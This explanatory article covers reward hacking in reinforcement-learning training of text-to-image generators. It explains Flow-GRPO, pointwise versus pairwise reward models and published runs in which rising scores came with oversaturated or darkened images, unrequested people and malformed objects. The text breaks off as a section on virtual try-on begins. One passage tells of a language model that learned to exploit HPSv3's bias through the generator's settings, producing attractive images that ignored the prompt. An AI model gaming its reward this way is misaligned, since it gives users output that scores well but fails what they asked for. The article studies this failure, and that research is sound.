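# Pointwise and Pairwise Rewards and Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning

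## How image generators are trained on reward scores

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on large collections of captioned images, which teaches it to produce pictures resembling those in the collection. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) argued that most uses call for something other than this resemblance, such as an image that people find attractive, and they proposed training for that goal directly. Many developers now do so by adding a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes images, a second model called the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring images more likely.

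The reward model's score only approximates human judgment, and training often raises the score while the pictures get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Proposals for preventing it differ on whether the reward model should score each image separately (a pointwise score) or compare images two at a time (a pairwise comparison). The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how training uses scores to change the generator.

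### From noise to picture

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Developers train its neural network by adding known amounts of noise to real images and having the network remove it. At each step of generation, the network takes the prompt and the current noisy image and outputs the center of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The sampler, the procedure that runs the steps, then draws the next, slightly less noisy image from that distribution.

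Most recent generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX among them, use a close relative of this method, flow matching. It draws a straight line between a real image $x_0$ and a noise image $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here the time $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The velocity along the line is constant, $v = x_1 - x_0$. The network $v_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, learns to predict this velocity from the noisy image, $t$ and the prompt. To generate an image, the sampler starts with random noise at $t = 1$ and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until $t$ reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps by default. Only the initial noise is random, so the same noise and prompt always produce the same image.

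### Putting randomness back into the steps

That determinism is an obstacle to reinforcement learning, which tries out variations and reinforces the ones that did well. The method also requires the probability of each variation under the current generator. Black and colleagues had found a way to calculate usable probabilities for diffusion models. Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image exactly, but each cleaning step is a draw from a Gaussian, and the probability of that draw has a simple formula. They therefore treated generation as a chain of decisions. At each step, the generator starts from the prompt, the time and the current noisy image, and its decision is the next image. The reward arrives only after the last step. A flow model makes no random draws during generation, so it provided neither the variation nor the simple probabilities.

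Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, supplied both by changing the sampler and leaving the network as it was. The ordinary sampler follows the equation $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$. Theirs follows

$$dx_t = \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right]dt + \sigma_t\,dw$$

where $dw$ is a small burst of fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The term in the inner brackets looks opaque but has a simple reading. On the straight line above, $x_t + (1-t)v$ equals $x_1$, so the term is the network's current estimate of the noise in the picture. Time runs from 1 down to 0, which means that the new sampler removes a little more of the estimated noise than the old one would, and then puts fresh noise in its place. Liu and colleagues derived the correction so that the two effects cancel: at every $t$ the images as a population keep the distribution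 they had under the original sampler. Each individual path is now random, and each step is a Gaussian draw with a probability that is easy to compute.

Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and tried several values of $a$ while training a model to render written text. At 0.1, the generator explored too little and improved slowly. It learned quickly at 0.7, and raising $a$ to 1.0 brought no further gain. Even more noise degraded the images so badly that they received no reward.

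A second change made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. During training, the sampler takes 10 steps instead of the usual 40. Ten-step images have color drift and blurred detail, but they are good enough for training because the algorithm uses only how the images for one prompt compare with one another. The reward model therefore scores rougher images during training than the ones users eventually get.

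### One training step

The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from work on language models that solve mathematics problems. The usual method before it, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the main one, to predict the reward, then compares each result's reward with that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced the extra network's prediction with the average reward of several answers to the same question.

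For images, a training step begins with a batch of prompts. verl-omni's *Flow-GRPO* (2026), a documentation page for a training library, gives an example in which the generator makes 16 images for each of 32 prompts, or 512 in all. Liu and colleagues made 24 images per prompt. The images for one prompt form a rollout group, and the algorithm compares them only with one another.

Take a single prompt $c$ and its group of $G$ images, $x_0^1$ to $x_0^G$. The reward model gives image $i$ the reward $R(x_0^i, c)$. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

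$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R(x_0^i, c) - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The formula uses the mean and standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the $G$ rewards in the group. Images with above-average rewards have positive advantages, so the update makes them more likely, while those with below-average rewards have negative advantages and become less likely. *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant $\delta$ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when every image has the same reward.

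Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 5 to every score or dividing every score by 100 would leave the advantages unchanged. The advantages therefore don't show whether the group as a whole scored well or badly, or how far apart its scores were.

All the denoising steps that led to an image share its advantage, since the reward arrives only at the end. The algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize

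$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^i\hat{A}^i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}^i\big) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$$\text{with}\quad \rho_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}{p_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and groups, and $T$ is the number of denoising steps. In the second line, $x_{t-1}$ is the image one step cleaner than $x_t$, $p$ is the probability of that step, and $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ stands for the weights that produced the images. The ratio $\rho$ measures how much more likely the updated generator is to take the same step. It starts at 1 and changes with the weights.

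The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developer chooses. For an image with a positive advantage, raising $\rho$ increases the objective only until $\rho$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$. For an image with a negative advantage, lowering $\rho$ increases the objective only until $\rho$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$. The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so if $\rho$ has moved the wrong way, the unclipped term applies and training can still correct it. Clipping therefore stops one batch of images from changing the generator too much. *GRPO-Guard* reports that clipping works less well for flow models than for language models, because the ratios in flow models average below 1 and vary in spread from one timestep to the next. Steps with positive advantages then fail to reach the upper limit, so clipping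 does not restrain overconfident positive updates.

The last term is KL regularization. $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next step, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their step distributions lie, and $\beta$ sets the price of the distance. Both distributions are Gaussians of equal width, so the divergence has a closed form:

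$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^2 \|v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$$

with $\Delta t$ the length of the step and $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's predicted velocity. The penalty is thus the squared difference between two predicted velocities, with a weight that depends on the time and the noise level. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts it in the objective and not from the reward, as PPO training commonly does, so that it never enters the advantage. Liu and colleagues, who credit the term with holding reward hacking down, set $\beta$ to 0.004 for training on object composition and on text rendering, and to 0.001 for training on human preference.

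### Two families of reward model

For some goals, a rule can supply the reward. Liu and colleagues used an object detector to check whether a picture showed the right number of giraffes. To score lettering, they counted the character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text. No such rule exists for judging whether a picture looks good or matches a long, loosely worded prompt, so developers use a trained reward model for those goals.

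CLIP-based scorers build on CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn an image and a caption each into a list of numbers, an embedding. CLIP's training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. A CLIP-based scorer reads off how close they are:

$$s(c, x) = \frac{E_{\mathrm{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\mathrm{img}}(x)}{\tau}$$

where $E_{\mathrm{txt}}$ and $E_{\mathrm{img}}$ are the two encoders, the dot is the inner product and $\tau$ is a scaling constant that CLIP learned in its own training. *Human Preference Score* (2023) uses 100 times the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which amounts to the same thing on another scale.

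Unmodified CLIP predicts people's preferences poorly, so developers fine-tune it on human choices. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) trained PickScore on more than half a million choices that users of a web application made between images for their own prompts. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) collected 798,090 choices covering 433,760 images for its scorer, HPSv2. On that paper's test set, HPSv2 predicted the preferred image 83.3% of the time and plain CLIP 65.1%, while one human annotator agreed with another 78.1% of the time. PickScore predicted the web application users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators. Both tests used images from existing generators, so they did not measure how well a scorer does on images from a generator trained for thousands of steps to raise that scorer's scores. Kirstain and colleagues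 also noticed that PickScore often chose a more attractive image than plain CLIP did, sometimes one that was less faithful to the prompt.

Vision-language reward models build on a language model that can read images. Black and colleagues used one indirectly in 2023: the model LLaVA described each generated picture in words, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. Later designs ask for a verdict. In Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, the reward model answers with a rating from 1 to 5. Like any language model it assigns a probability to each possible next token, the unit of text it works in, and the score is the expected value over the five rating tokens:

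$$R(x, c) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s \mid x, c)$$

If the model puts probability 0.1 on "3", 0.6 on "4" and 0.3 on "5", the image's score is the weighted average, 4.2. Using only the most likely token would give 4, and many images in a group would tie.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, list other vision-language reward models, including some that output a score directly, such as UnifiedReward, and some that have an extra output layer for the score. Their own reward model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" as answers to whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the sum of the two probabilities.

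Reward models in the same family compute scores in a similar way, but they can learn from different kinds of human judgment. A widely used aesthetics predictor from the LAION project, which Black and colleagues used as a reward, applies a linear formula to CLIP embeddings. It was trained on 176,000 ratings that people gave to images on a scale from 1 to 10. It belongs to the same family as HPSv2, but it was not trained on choices between two images.

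### Three meanings of "pairwise"

Papers use the word "pairwise" for three different things, which belong to three different moments in the life of a reward model.

One way to collect human judgments is to show people two images for the same prompt and ask them to choose the better one. Kirstain and colleagues tried several formats in their web application and found that annotators agreed most when they saw two images and could declare a tie. Pairs can also be taken from a longer ranking. For the HPSv2 training data, annotators ranked images in groups of four, and each ranking yields six pairs. People can also rate each image by itself. Xu and colleagues collected both choices between two images and separate ratings on a five-point scale.

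"Pairwise" can also describe the training of the reward model. The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry loss. It assumes that the chance of people preferring one image to another depends on the difference between their scores. For a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$, the assumed probability of the choice that people made is

$$P(x_w \text{ beats } x_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(R(x_w,\,c)\,-\,R(x_l,\,c)\right)}}$$

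and the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\sum_{(x_w,\,x_l,\,c)} \log P(x_w \text{ beats } x_l)$$

Training lowers the loss by pushing the preferred image's score above the rejected one's. HPSv2 and PickScore were trained this way too. Their probability is a softmax over the two scores, which reduces to the same expression, and PickScore's version also allows ties. A model trained on separate ratings instead minimizes $(R(x,c) - y)^2$, the squared difference between its score and the human rating $y$.

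The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score does not change the loss, so a scorer trained this way has no fixed zero and no particular score that means "good". This is not a problem for GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant. *DeepSeekMath* similarly notes that comparing answers within a group suits reward models trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

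A reward model trained on pairs of images still scores one image at a time. HPSv2, for example, takes a prompt and a single image and returns a number. It therefore works as a pointwise scorer, but the accurate term is "pairwise-trained scorer".

The remaining meaning of "pairwise" is that the reward itself is computed by comparing images. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) have the judge choose the better image in every pair from the same rollout group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Only this practice removes pointwise scoring from the generator's training. Collecting annotations as choices between images and training with the Bradley–Terry loss both leave it in place.

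Papers often blur the last two meanings. Xu and colleagues compare a "pairwise" reward model with a "pointwise" one and prefer the pointwise, but both models score a single image during reinforcement learning. The models differ in annotation format and training loss. Wang and colleagues class HPSv2 as pointwise because it scores images singly. So a scorer with Bradley–Terry training counts as pairwise in one paper and pointwise in the other. The two papers' seemingly opposite conclusions concern different questions. Xu and colleagues tested how to train a scorer, while Wang and colleagues tested whether to score single images at all.

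### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They separate the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from a proxy reward, which the training process can compute. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns; in image generation a policy is a generator with a particular setting of its weights. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

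$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score and worsens the result.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic. The proxy therefore scores cleaning the attic alone (1 point) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (0 points), although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. They prove, however, that when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, any two rewards are hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank every policy alike. No reward model for images ranks every possible generator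 exactly as people would, so for any such model there is probably some generator that scores higher and looks worse. The practical question is whether training reaches it.

The definition does not specify how bad a result must be to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking has occurred when the trained policy receives less true reward than the policy it started from. True quality often rises at first and falls only later, while the proxy reward rises throughout. Under this test, a generator whose quality has fallen from its peak but is still above its starting level has not hacked its reward. Work on image generation uses the term more loosely, for any stretch of training in which the score rises while quality, as people would judge it, falls.

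Researchers understand fairly well why reward scores and real quality diverge only later in training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), high scores go with real quality early on, but strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were scarce in the reward model's own training data. The scores for those outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

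The main symptoms of reward hacking in text-to-image training include oversaturation and aesthetic collapse. Oversaturation is unnaturally intense color. When Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on a scorer from the HPS family, backgrounds became vivid and then unrealistic. In aesthetic collapse, a generator's images converge on one look regardless of the prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the KL term, the images settled into a single style and different starting noise produced nearly identical results, although automatic measures of image quality did not fall.

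Prompt drift occurs when a model's images match the prompt less and less as training proceeds. In the HPS run of Hong and colleagues, measures of whether the right objects appeared in the right arrangement fell while the aesthetic score rose, so a developer who tracked only the aesthetic score would have missed the drift.

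## What CLIP-based and vision-language rewards do to images

DDPO (Black and colleagues) and DRaFT, two early methods for training diffusion models on reward scores, date from 2023. According to Hong and colleagues, the DRaFT paper already reported that trained generators sometimes lost variety and took on visual patterns specific to the reward.

DRaFT's rewards included HPSv2 and PickScore, both CLIP-based scorers. Many developers have since moved to vision-language reward models, which predict people's choices somewhat better. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tested scorers on four sets of image pairs in which people had picked a favorite. On average, HPSv2 matched people's choices 70.1% of the time and PickScore 69.5%. Among the vision-language models, UnifiedReward reached 72.8%, and HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2 built on Qwen2-VL, reached 74.8%. HPSv2 was slightly ahead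 of UnifiedReward on one of the four sets.

Published training runs are better evidence of a reward's effect on images than its accuracy on ready-made pairs. In most of the runs, generators trained on vision-language rewards follow the prompt better than those trained on CLIP-based scores, but their images still drift in style, gain people and lettering that were not in the prompt, and contain malformed limbs and objects.

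### One generator, two scorers

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. As baselines for their win-rate method, they trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, once with HPSv2 as the reward and once with UnifiedReward. Both runs used the same 5,000 prompts and groups of 8 images. The images in each group started from the same noise, so they differed only because of the randomness the sampler added during generation.

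Wang and colleagues built the benchmark UniGenBench to measure how well images follow prompts. It has 600 prompts that do not occur in training, each with one to five specific requirements, such as the number of objects or the relative position of two objects. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro classifies each requirement as met or unmet, and the score is the percentage met. In a sample of 400 classifications, 83% matched the majority judgment of five human annotators. Two older benchmarks, GenEval and T2I-CompBench, also test whether the right objects appear with the right properties and in the right places.

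| FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench overall | UniGenBench style | UniGenBench layout | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.30 | 83.90 | 71.83 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 58.77 | 75.20 | 67.91 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| Trained on UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 86.10 | 73.51 | 67.28 | 50.20 |

Under HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images grew more and more saturated, and their quality collapsed at around step 160. Prompt-following also declined, with scores falling in all ten categories of UniGenBench, though some by very little. The largest fall, 8.7 points, was in style, which tests whether a picture has the visual form the prompt requested. One would expect style to fall most if every picture moves toward the same vivid look.

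Training on HPSv2 apparently improved the texture and shape of objects but made their number and placement less reliable. On GenEval, the score for producing the right number of objects fell from 71.56 to 62.81, and the score for giving each object its own color from 42.25 to 34.75. On T2I-CompBench, the scores for counting and spatial arrangement also fell, but texture rose from 62.66 to 66.13 and shape from 48.32 to 51.55.

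UnifiedReward's score also rose throughout training, but the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style instead of intense color. Prompt-following got better, whereas it had declined with the previous scorer. All ten categories of UniGenBench improved, and GenEval's score for giving each object its own color rose to 49.50.

The style score rose by 2.2 points in the run whose pictures turned dark, probably because the benchmark tests only for the style named in the prompt, so a watercolor that is much too dark still passes. The evidence for the darkening is therefore visual. Wang and colleagues show images from successive stages of training, and the images get visibly darker. PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor all gave higher scores after both runs, so checking them would not have revealed the problem either.

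The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain. In the comparison above, untrained FLUX.1-dev scores 61.30 on UniGenBench overall and 83.90 on style, but elsewhere the same paper reports 60.97 and 85.00. Repeated measurements of one model can evidently differ by about a point in a single category. The overall changes and the drop in style under HPSv2 are much larger than that, but the 0.15 drop in world knowledge under HPSv2 is smaller and could be noise.

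The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the language model inside UnifiedReward, because the two scorers differ in size, training data and how they produce a score. Wang and colleagues attribute both failures to the way GRPO magnifies small differences in score. That could explain why a generator goes too far, but the scorer must determine whether it moves toward vivid color or toward darkness.

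### Single rewards on Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on one reward at a time, for about 3,000 steps each, and compared the results. Janus-Pro produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text, so it has no denoising steps.

The three rewards were HPS, the CLIP-based scorer; Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in a text; and ORM (outcome reward model), a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge only whether an image matches its prompt. UnifiedReward is also a vision-language reward, but it covers image quality as well as the match.

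Each reward changed the images in a recognizable way. The HPS run produced the vivid, unrealistic backgrounds already described, and its metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM had nearly the opposite effect, producing simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle and little around them. The images also lost variety and realism. In these two runs, prompt-matching scores rose while scores for human preference, aesthetics and technical image quality fell.

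ORM is a language model that reads images, while Grounding DINO draws boxes around objects. Yet both pushed the generator toward the same kind of picture, presumably because both measure whether the requested content is present and give no credit for anything else in the image. In this case, what the reward measures mattered more than the type of model.

Hong and colleagues repeated the runs on a larger Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters and used other models to judge the results. On the WISE benchmark, GPT-4o rates how well an image fits its prompt (consistency), how realistic it is and how attractive it is. The EvalAlign benchmark measures faithfulness, meaning how accurately the image's content matches reality.

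| Janus-Pro-7B | Consistency (WISE) | Realism (WISE) | Aesthetics (WISE) | Faithfulness (EvalAlign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.869 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.854 |
| Trained on Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.896 |
| Trained on ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.861 |

The consistency scores follow the same pattern as on FLUX.1-dev. Training on HPS, the CLIP-based scorer, made the images more attractive but less faithful to the prompt, while training on ORM, the vision-language scorer, slightly improved the match. On a third benchmark, the text-image correspondence score likewise fell from 0.542 to 0.521 with HPS and rose to 0.556 with ORM.

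The effect on realism is less clear. GPT-4o rated the ORM images as more realistic than those of the untrained model, while EvalAlign's faithfulness score fell slightly. Both changes are small and both scores come from models, so they are weak evidence that the vision-language reward made the pictures more lifelike. With the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, WISE scores rose in every category under every reward, even HPS. This model started from much lower scores (0.242 for consistency), and perhaps almost any sensible reward improves a weak generator at first.

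Hong and colleagues found that some images in every run, whatever the reward, had broken structure, which they call structural artifacts. Examples include tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines, and a human body merged with the head of a bear. Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together did not eliminate these artifacts.

### How reward models score malformed images

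Structural artifacts could survive training because the reward models fail to detect them. To test this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, but only one was free of artifacts by human judgment. A scorer received 1 for rating the artifact-free image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for rating it lower, and its accuracy was the average over all pairs. Random guessing or giving every image the same score would yield an accuracy of about 0.5.

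| Scorer | Type | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP-based | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetics predictor | CLIP-based | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | built on BLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | vision-language | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ORM | vision-language | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| DeQA | vision-language | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
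| Grounding DINO | object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |

HPS did about as well as chance, and the aesthetics predictor did worse, giving the malformed image the higher score in 118 pairs. UnifiedReward and ORM had better totals, but ORM gave both images the same score in most pairs, and UnifiedReward did so in almost half. When their two scores differed, they were usually right, UnifiedReward in 86 of 110 pairs and ORM in 39 of 53.

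Judging by the table, using a language model to read images does not seem to be enough to catch a malformed hand. DeQA, a vision-language scorer for image quality, did no better than chance, and the most accurate scorer in the table, ImageReward, is an encoder-based model from 2023. But a vision-language reward that Hong and colleagues built specifically to detect artifacts reached 0.80, so such models can do the task when designed for it.

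In GRPO, images in a group that receive the same reward also receive the same advantage, even if one has a defect that the reward model doesn't penalize. Suppose a group has four images. Two contain every requested object and score 1.0, although one of them shows a person with three arms. The other two lack an object and score 0.4. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The update gives the image with three arms the same weight as the clean one, so it reinforces the extra arm along with the correct content, even though the reward model gave no credit for the arm.

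If all four images tie, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty to the update. This is harmless when the images really are equally good, but when one of them is malformed, the update leaves out a comparison that could have trained the generator to avoid the defect.

Scoring the worse of two images higher does more direct damage than scoring both the same. For a test prompt asking for a photo of a bird above a pair of scissors, ORM gave both images zero, while HPS gave 0.2795 to the clean image and 0.2988 to the malformed one. If the two images had been in the same training group, the malformed one would have received the larger advantage under HPS. Such errors would roughly cancel out over many groups if they were random, but they accumulate if they depend on something the generator can control, such as vivid color.

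The two kinds of scorer leave artifacts in place for different reasons. HPS produces a preference for every pair, but that preference is almost unrelated to the defect. ORM and UnifiedReward often produce no preference. Neither kind reliably pushes training toward well-formed objects. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues tracked their artifact detector's score during training and found that no existing reward raised it meaningfully.

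### Why CLIP-based scores favor certain looks

CLIP-based scores depend on how CLIP compares images with text and on the human choices developers use to fine-tune it. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first influence and describes a scoring paradox, in which a richly detailed image can score lower than a plain one that shows only what the prompt mentions, even though people prefer the detailed one.

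Their explanation divides the information in an image $v$ into two parts:

$$I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v \mid t)$$

The first part, $I(v;t)$, is what the image shares with the text $t$. The second, $I(v \mid t)$, is everything else in the picture, such as texture, atmosphere and background. CLIP's score is a cosine, which divides by the lengths of both embeddings. Ba and colleagues approximate the score by analogy:

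$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\bigl(I(v;t)+I(v \mid t)\bigr)}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt contains 4 units of information. An image that conveys 2 of them and has 5 units of other content scores $2/\sqrt{4 \cdot 7}$, or about 0.38. If the image conveys all 4, the score rises to $4/\sqrt{4 \cdot 9}$, or about 0.67. The numerator cannot grow any further, so raising the other content from 5 units to 12 only lowers the score, to $4/\sqrt{4 \cdot 16} = 0.5$.

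The formula implies that using CLIP score as a reward helps a generator that still gets prompts wrong but harms one that already gets them right. Ba and colleagues therefore expect older reward models to improve early versions of Stable Diffusion but push recent ones toward sparse, unattractive images. The formula is a heuristic, because the cosine of two learned embeddings may not track these quantities of information.

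Ba and colleagues tested the idea by having a language model write richer versions of simple prompts, then generating images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. With the richer prompts, the score from an aesthetics predictor rose from 6.56 to 6.78, while plain CLIP's score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward's from 0.955 to 0.914. The fine-tuned scorers barely changed, with HPSv2 going from 0.277 to 0.276 and PickScore from 22.03 to 22.01.

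They also paired detailed images from strong generators with images that people had preferred in the Pick-a-Pic collection, and counted the detailed image as the right answer. Plain CLIP scored it higher 52.8% of the time, HPSv2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%. The detailed images came from better generators, so the test measures more than detail. Still, fine-tuning on human choices seems to remove much of the bias against detailed images, and the paradox applies more to plain CLIP than to HPSv2 or PickScore.

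They also trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on each scorer, following the scorer's gradient as DRaFT does. Training on plain CLIP lowered the GenEval score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.69 to 0.13, and the aesthetics score from 6.29 to 5.18. The paradox cannot account for all of this, because a sparse picture that shows the requested objects would still pass GenEval, and these pictures mostly failed it. The images must also have stopped matching the prompts.

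The fine-tuned scorers did far less harm. HPSv2 altered the tone of the images and added hardly any detail. PickScore added detail but distorted style and color, and GenEval's color score fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Neither scorer appears to have pushed the images toward sparseness.

Oversaturation therefore needs another explanation, and the obvious candidate is the human choices used to train the scorer. Hong and colleagues attribute the vivid look to HPS's higher scores for aesthetically appealing images. People choosing quickly between two pictures may often pick the more colorful one, and a scorer trained on many such choices will score colorful images higher. Training against that scorer can then make the generator's images much more saturated than those people would have liked.

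If that is right, a vision-language model fine-tuned on similar choices should acquire similar tastes. HPSv3 makes it possible to check.

### Pictures with people nobody asked for

HPSv3 has the same purpose as HPSv2 but is built on a much stronger model and was trained on 1.17 million image comparisons. It was the most accurate scorer that Liu, Yang and colleagues tested, but it is also easy to hack.

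*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes an image from a generator trained on HPSv3 for 500 steps. The prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. A second scorer, using a list of explicit criteria, rated the image high on surface quality but low on matching the details of the prompt.

Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, found the same weakness without changing the image generator's weights. They trained a language model to choose the generator's settings: the wording of the prompt at each stage of denoising, a "negative" prompt listing what to avoid, the strength of the prompt's influence and the schedule of noise levels. With HPSv3 as the reward, the language model learned to produce attractive images that did not follow the prompt, and the researchers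 concluded that HPSv3 was a poor reward for this purpose. Because the generator's weights were fixed, the failure shows that a language model can exploit a scorer's bias just by steering a generator within what it can already do.

These cases qualify the result from UnifiedReward. A vision-language scorer can interpret a prompt well enough to improve prompt-following, but only if its training gave the prompt enough weight. HPSv3 is a vision-language scorer like UnifiedReward, but it fails more like HPS because it rewards beauty more than accuracy.

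Unrequested people also appear with a third kind of reward model, which uses neither CLIP's paired encoders nor a vision-language model. Most current generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Liu, Yang and colleagues built a reward model that scores latents directly, so that training can skip the decoder. They added a scoring component to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and trained the resulting model on about 800,000 human choices from HPDv3, the collection used to train HPSv3.

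They then used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO, generating 18 images for each of 32 prompts per step. As a check, they tracked PickScore, which was not used in training. PickScore rose with the reward at first, but later stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding human figures to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and using an anime or illustrated style whenever the prompt did not specify a realistic one.

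Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the human figures to the reward model's tendency to score images with people higher. They also found that it scores an attractive image that departs slightly from the prompt above a plainer one that matches it exactly, and they suspect that most reward models built on pretrained vision models share this bias.

CLIP-based rewards have the problem too. *E-GRPO* (2026) reports that training on HPS alone gave oversaturated images, so its training also used a CLIP reward to counteract this. Training on both rewards still produced human faces and humanoid shapes where none belonged, for prompts such as a jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod or alien flowers in front of mythical mountains.

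The same intrusion of people into images thus occurred with scorers built on three architectures: an encoder that matches images with captions, a language model that reads images, and the core of an image generator. All the scorers learned from large collections of human choices between generated images, and the intrusion probably comes from those choices. Perhaps the choosers liked pictures with people in them, or such pictures were better in other ways and the scorers learned the wrong cue. In either case, replacing the model inside the scorer while keeping the data would not help. The anime drift is harder to explain because it appears in only one of these reports.

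### How the form of the judgment shapes the drift

How developers ask a vision-language model to judge images also affects the images that the trained model generates. The clearest evidence comes from a related task, virtual try-on, in which a model takes pictures of a person and a garment and generates an image of the person wearing it. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compares several forms of reward on this task and describes how each one went wrong.

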